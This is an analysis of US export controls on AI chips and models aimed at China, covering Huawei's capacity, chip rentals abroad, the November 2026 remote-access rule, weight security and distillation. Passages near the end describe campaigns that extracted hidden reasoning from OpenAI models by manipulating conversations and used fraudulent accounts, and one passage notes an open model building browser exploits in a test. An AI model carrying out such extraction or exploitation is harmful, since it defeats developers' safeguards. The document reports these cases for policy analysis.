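CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, and argues that the company would make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. Epoch's figures do not support this, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, close to what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Both estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

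The gap is also visible in single data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill them. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent chance that the true total is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e.

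Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, so comparing either of them with Colossus 2 would give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

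China as a whole is less far behind than Huawei because it also has Nvidia chips. Since 2022, China has added about 10 percent of the world's new AI computing power, including chips it made itself, and the United States has added 72 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Does denial speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build what it can no longer buy, and their favourite example is supercomputers. In 2013 China's Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, became the world's fastest computer. In early 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, and Intel could not get a licence to supply the chips for an upgrade. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and ran on 40,960 processors designed in China. It held the world record for two years.

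The timing weakens the example. Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor and build a record-breaking machine around it, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer had already used Chinese processors in 2011. The ban probably brought the programme more money and support, but did not start it. Tianhe-2 is a better example of substitution. Its operators replaced the Intel accelerators with Chinese ones and nearly doubled its speed, although the upgraded machine did not enter the world rankings until 2018.

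TaihuLight also had slow memory. In 2016 it scored lower than the older Tianhe-2 on a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data. TaihuLight set a world record with 40,960 processors, but China now needs millions of AI chips, which are much harder for its factories to produce in that quantity.

For AI chips, the critics can point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the best-known open-weight models. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). DeepSeek would have less reason to do the difficult work of adapting its software for Huawei's chips if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

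Work on the software may matter more than the chips themselves. Nvidia's software is so good partly because the leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could now do the same for Huawei, whose software is years behind. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a full training run of an earlier model, R2, and went back to Nvidia chips. Chinese AI companies are using more domestic chips, but they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

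The planned cluster also shows how scarce the chips are. Its 160,000 chips would be half the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. At half an H100 each, they come to about 80,000 H100e, roughly the same computing power as Horinger.

Beijing wanted to replace American technology before the AI chip controls existed. CSIS describes an earlier order for government agencies and many state companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to supply them with a 7-nanometre AI chip when the 2020 rule cut it off from TSMC, which made the chip. Nvidia got the business instead, so in this case the rule delayed the replacement of American technology. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* also describes home-made technology as a top priority for Beijing, "especially" under American controls, which suggests that the controls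 strengthened an existing policy.

Some also argue that scarcity made Chinese AI companies more inventive. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. CSIS replies that every leading AI company tries to use its chips efficiently, including those with plenty of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

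The substitution argument is strongest against controls on finished chips. Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise win, and their money funds better chips. Selling more Nvidia chips would reduce demand for Huawei's, but CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

Controls on machines and memory also create customers for Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers take much longer to catch up. SMIC has never had access to EUV machines, which gave China a strong reason to develop its own. The Soviet bloc had a similar incentive to make its own chips and still fell years behind. China has far more money and engineers than the Soviet bloc did, and it will probably build a working EUV machine eventually. ASML's chief executive has said the ban will leave China 10 to 15 years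 behind the West.

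## Renting restricted chips through foreign data centres

A Chinese company that cannot get enough good chips at home can also rent them in a country such as Malaysia. Renting them this way was mostly lawful until November 2026.

### Why renting was legal

American rules required a licence to ship an H100 to China or to sell one to a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chip without a licence. It was then largely free to sell the computing time as it chose, because BIS did not count computing sold as a service as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a similar view of software. A company that let foreigners run a program on its American server was not exporting the program, provided they could not download it or otherwise get its code.

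That view fits AI poorly because a customer can rent thousands of chips for three months to train a model, then download it and run it on far fewer chips in China.

Some rentals were illegal even under the old rules. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026) warned in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* that a company could face penalties for renting controlled chips if it was on the Entity List and had no permission, hid its real owner behind a foreign shell company, or gave the provider false documents. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so providers cannot be sure whether BIS will penalise them for past deals.

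### Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand

People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home. Training needs more computing power, while weaker chips in China can often handle users' questions.

The Wall Street Journal has described several deals. In early 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held training data to use on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, equal to roughly 5,300 H100s, for a data centre whose customer was the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. In March 2026 the newspaper reported a much larger plan by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Those chips would equal about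 83,000 H100s, roughly the computing power of Huawei's whole site at Horinger.

Other arrangements are public, but their scale is hard to estimate. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the state of Johor. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of training models in Thailand on a cluster of GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip. By early August BIS had reportedly begun investigating how Chinese companies were gaining access to Nvidia chips through third countries.

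There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much of China's computing is rented abroad. The three deals with known sizes total about 91,000 H100e, or around 5 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at home at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. The true share could be much higher, since nobody has to announce a rental contract, or lower if ByteDance's plan fell through.

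Electricity gives another rough check. Caijing cites a research firm's finding that data centre capacity under contract in Johor rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. China's data centres have over 24,000 megawatts, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. Johor is small by comparison, and much of its capacity serves other customers or does ordinary cloud work. But an H100 draws only about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a twentieth of Johor's contracted capacity would power enough H100s to match Horinger. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing, so a twentieth does not seem an unreasonable guess.

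### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent too many of them to the wrong customers. It does not treat all renting as an export.

An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

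Sites that share work and data as one system count together towards the limit. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it buys the chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the owner or operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule still covers chips placed inside foreign-made equipment, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

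Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat affects future purchases, since a chip already installed in Johor may never be exported again. It should still influence companies that expect to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. ZTE obeyed Washington in 2018 largely because it, too, needed to keep buying US technology.

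Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a website shows its users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This part is aimed more at smuggling than at renting, and should make it harder for a new local company to order thousands of chips.

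### What 12 million TPP can do

At about 15,800 TPP for each H100, the limit is

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

or about 330 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's standard racks. The Indonesian deal was about seven times the limit, and ByteDance's plan more than a hundred times. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

In a training run, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data. Assume that it achieves 40 percent of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 760 of them would perform

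*760 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's frontier AI law, would need more than 40 times as many. The same chips would also take years to train some older models.

| Training run | H100-hours | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 31 million | Nearly 5 years |
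| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 70 million | More than 10 years |

The DeepSeek row shows that a developer could still train a strong model within the limit. DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading American models on many tests when it came out in December 2024, and its final training used H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The training needed so little computing power partly because it used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the measure multiplies speed by bit length. A fixed limit also becomes looser as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing.

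The limit is even looser for running finished models. DeepSeek reported that over one day in early 2025 it served all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s. A data centre just below the limit could handle two fifths of that workload. So the rule should make it much harder to train the largest models on rented chips, but an army or ministry could run a good existing model without coming near the limit.

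### What providers know about their customers

A provider always knows how many chips a customer is renting, because it assigns them and bills for them, so the limit is fairly easy to apply once the provider knows who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), they must also identify the end users.

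In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In January 2026 customer checks became a condition of selling H200s to China. Exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are based in China or seven other places, or have parent companies there, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

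Ownership is harder to check. In the reported Johor arrangement, one company owned the building, another ran the chips and a third used them, so the building's owner might know only its tenant. A company that registers in Singapore and pays from a Singapore bank will look Singaporean unless someone traces its shareholders. Even BIS seems to have trouble with company records. When it blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms in November, it listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but Malaysian officials said the company did not operate there. Tan points out that it is an Indonesian subsidiary.

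The provider also has limited knowledge of what the chips are doing. Training tends to use many chips at full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas answering users' questions produces a more uneven load. But recommender systems also need training, which from outside can look much like training a language model. ByteDance and Alibaba both run huge recommender systems and develop leading AI models. If either rents 10,000 chips for recommendations, the provider may have to rely on the company's word. The exemption looks like the weakest part of the rule, because the companies most likely to qualify for it are also among those with the most use for extra training chips.

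Avoiding the limit by splitting work among providers is hard for large training runs. A customer that stayed just under the limit at each data centre would need 43 of them to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, over connections far slower than those inside a single building. If the sites were joined closely enough to work as one system, they would probably count as linked, although this is less clear when they belong to unrelated companies. Small experiments and everyday use of finished models are easy to split, because the separate jobs hardly need to communicate.

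A data centre could avoid the rule by using chips made without American technology, but few exist. Huawei's factories still use American tools, and the company has few chips to spare for data centres abroad while Chinese customers want more than it can make. Such chips could open a real gap in the rule in the 2030s, when China may have its own supply chain.

Chips inside the United States are a more immediate gap in the rule, which covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A data centre in Virginia that bought its chips in the United States has done none of these, so on its face the rule does not stop it from renting those chips to a Chinese company. American officials can at least inspect that data centre and demand its records.

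### Cutting off access

The operator of rented chips can cut off a customer's access within minutes. After the November blacklisting, Malaysia's investment agency began telling every data centre operator in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them services.

Rentals also leave contracts, payment and login records, and electricity bills, which investigators can check against one another long after the customer has gone. Smuggled servers leave records too, but the Supermicro case suggests that much of that paperwork may be false.

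A company that loses access after two months may keep a partly trained model and continue elsewhere, because developers regularly save copies during training in case of hardware faults. The conditions for H200 sales included limits on moving model weights, but a provider would find these hard to enforce against a customer entitled to download its own results. Cutting off a customer therefore makes much difference only if someone notices the problem early and acts quickly.

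Enforcement has been slow so far. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but BIS did not blacklist it until November 2026. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

Politics may also affect how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the new rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen such a thing before. BIS still has to enforce the rule, and case-by-case review lets it approve many licences or very few without changing the text.

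### Lenders, host governments and Beijing

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. It has approved 117 data centres, and 55 of them are operating.

Banks pulled back even before the rule came out. Bankers said they had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia (Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a data centre project in Malaysia said that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", and that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese customers (Mustaffa (2026), *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). These are estimates by people in the business during a bad month, and some of the projects might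 have failed anyway. But if the estimates are roughly right, Chinese demand was a large part of the boom.

The rule may hurt American companies much less, because they do not need the five-country licences and can keep importing chips to Malaysia while local rivals wait for approval. A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that money would be hardest to raise for projects that depend on Chinese customers.

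Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. A few days before the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On November 18 he said operators should comply with the American restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify what it required (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia has good reason to cooperate, because countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing under the rule. Hong Kong, by contrast, has refused to enforce American sanctions on Russia, and traders there have continued to supply Russia.

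China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Such statements follow almost every new American control, so they are little evidence of how much this one hurts. But the rule came out at an awkward time, during a fragile trade truce and on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

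### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct approach. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. It would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate remote use of a controlled chip in the same way as shipment of the chip. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caijing, and sent it to the Senate. It had not become law when BIS issued its own rule.

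The bill would still add to the November rule, which requires BIS to find an export, re-export or transfer before it can act against a rental. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, including rentals of chips that have never left the United States. A law would also be harder to reverse than the rule, which a later administration could withdraw without Congress. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold and the counting of linked sites to be among the main points companies challenge.

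## Model weights, distillation and model access

A customer who trains a model on rented chips takes the result home as a file. The file holds the model's parameters, nearly all of them weights, and a trillion parameters at 8 bits each fill about one terabyte. An internet connection that carries 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, would move that in

*8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits a second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours*

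Some open-weight models are bigger. 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would take about two and a half days to transfer over the same connection, and would fit on a single hard drive. Each new copy costs almost nothing, as with Cuba's weekly package.

A restricted state can benefit from a foreign model in four ways. It can download a published model, steal an unpublished one, train its own model on a better model's outputs, or use a model over the internet as a customer. American export law has barely regulated any of these.

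### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States had tried before to control the export of something that anyone could copy. Until the end of 1996, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years on whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book in 1995, because the rules on software did not cover books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

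Companies with sales to protect were more careful. From 1992 they could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Nvidia designed the A800 and H20, like Netscape's weaker browser, to stay just inside a published limit.

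By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the Clinton administration gave in and let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. Programmers could also post public source code online if they notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries such as Cuba and North Korea remained banned.

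The encryption precedent fits open-weight models well, because no licence could recall PGP once it was public, and the American rules protected little when foreign suppliers also offered encryption. It is a poor fit for closed models. Any competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but only the developer (and perhaps its cloud providers) holds a closed model's weights. PGP also ran on a home computer, while a large AI model needs several servers full of expensive chips. Good encryption stays good for decades, but a leading AI model falls behind within months.

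### ECCN 4E091, the control on closed weights

The Biden administration tried to control only closed model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, added model weights to the control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also extended the entry to some weights produced outside the United States, through a version of the foreign direct product rule.

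It is unclear whom the licence requirement would have stopped. It would have applied to the owners of model weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no wish to send their best weights to Beijing, and thieves would have ignored it. It would have mattered more to companies that keep copies of their models in foreign data centres to serve customers there, because it would have governed which countries could host those copies.

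The rule also closed a gap in the controls on renting chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would end in an unauthorised export of a controlled model, which in effect barred providers from selling those services to Chinese customers. Another part warned American cloud companies about customers that were subsidiaries of foreign firms and might send the finished weights home. The gap reopened when officials dropped the rule, and stayed open until the remote access rule of November 2026.

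DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the entry would not have covered it even if its developer had been American and had kept the weights secret.

Entry 4E091 was dropped along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The November 2026 rule then deleted the entry, according to Morrison Foerster. It had been in the regulations for 22 months, but no one ever had to comply with it, so there is no evidence of how well such a control would work.

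### How far behind the free models are

A restricted state does not need smugglers to obtain an open-weight model. Of the six measures of a leak, the one that matters here is delay, which is how long an open model takes to match the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a broad index of tests to the release of the open model's weights. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

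Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

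The lag looks longer for hacking too. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model in October 2026. It scored between OpenAI's March model, GPT-5.4, and its April model, GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

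Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own test results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

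| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

A model six months behind the best can still be used to do a lot of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $1,000 buys about two days on an eight-chip server, which North Korea's hackers can easily afford. The developer of a closed model can watch for such use and ban the user, but AISI stresses that releasing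 the weights permanently removes that option.

Most of the best open models are Chinese. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a strategy of publishing models and quickly putting them to use across the economy. It leaves open whether China chose this strategy or adapted to a shortage of chips. If the shortage was the reason, American chip controls have helped give Russia, Iran and North Korea free access to good models. China could also end that access, and the other restricted states would lose far more than China if its companies stopped publishing.

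### Theft of closed weights

The best-known leak of model weights began in February 2023, when Meta announced a model called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. No hacking has been reported. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and that July it published the next version for almost anyone to use. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model. In both cases, as in the diversion of chips, the owner gave the goods to somebody it had approved and then lost control of them. But weights can be copied, so one dishonest recipient was enough to supply the whole world.

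Companies now give the weights of their best closed models to very few outsiders, so a restricted state would probably have to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the think tank RAND defined five security levels based on the kinds of attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A lone professional | Up to $10,000 |
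| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state agency, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could yet reach the fifth security level, and that doing so would take years and government help. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop a government that specifically targeted it. Keeping model weights secret therefore offers real protection against Cuba, less against North Korea, and perhaps little against a determined effort by China or Russia.

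The size of the file helps the defender somewhat. One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, a terabyte would take

*8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days*

to get out, which gives the company three months to notice. Encryption software never had this protection, because a program the size of PGP can leave in seconds.

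There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The known incidents of 2025 and 2026 exposed things other than such weights.

- In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that intruders at Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on its website, had taken the names and email addresses of some customers. They took no weights.
- In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for China. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters, which is the kind of knowledge that a country short of computing power needs.
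- From July 2026 outsiders extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models by manipulating conversations with them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that they did not break its encryption or get into a database.

This record is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy agency would hide a successful theft. A stolen file is also harder to notice than the missing chips at Megaspeed, because copying it leaves the original in place.

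If a state can download an equally good open-weight model about three months later, stealing today's best released model gains it only about three months. It would gain more by stealing an unreleased model, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. Terrorists and small states would gain the most from weights that nobody has published. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues on these grounds that governments must protect the weights of the most advanced systems much as they protect other sensitive weapons information.

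### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using answers to build competing models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it.

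An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers were also training defence systems on the output of models from OpenAI and Anthropic (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)).

The American companies say that others have done this on a much larger scale. According to Fudan University, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI linked part of the July campaign against its models to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

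The US government sided with the companies in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) from American models, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

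China denies little of this. When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry said the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)).

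Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

The 16 million exchanges were probably too few to replace ordinary training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But developers add such examples mainly at the end of training, when the model has already learned language and facts and needs to learn how to reason or use tools. At that stage, a few thousand good examples can matter a great deal.

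The agencies' evidence against DeepSeek is also weaker than their language suggests. They allege that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out after that, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updates or successors, but it could not have used them to train the original R1, which first persuaded many people that China had caught up.

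The timing also limits how much data from Claude Fable 5 could have contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of this data to train K3. But Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around June 9, 2026, and Moonshot had announced K3 by the end of July. A few weeks is long enough to improve a nearly finished model but not to train one that large from scratch.

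Chinese commentators offer Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese companies can make progress without training on the answers of American models. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the model improved even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from its own designs. The lag behind American models at release did shrink, from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But the defences improved late, and Moonshot could have collected the data before then. 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's tests succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The Chinese models of 2027 will be a better test, because the lag should grow if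 distillation was the main cause of Chinese companies' progress.

OpenAI has some evidence that hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation less effective. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. However, the service must still give customers answers to be useful, and a rival can still learn something from them.

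Distillation may also transfer skills unevenly. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at attacking software, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation. One plausible reason is that a student model learns little about tasks its teacher refuses to do.

The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Gus Weiss similarly proposed feeding the KGB doctored products in the early 1980s. But if OpenAI or Anthropic wrongly suspected a paying customer, that customer would get worse answers.

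### Accounts in unsupported countries

American export law has mostly let companies decide whether people in China may use their models, since BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. Broader sanctions forbid most dealings with Cuba and North Korea. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers' access in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic refused service to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever it operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

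Such rules are hard to apply because there are many customers and each is small. A committee report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found vendors openly selling accounts for American models on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. The top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. According to the report, major customers of services that resell access also include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities.

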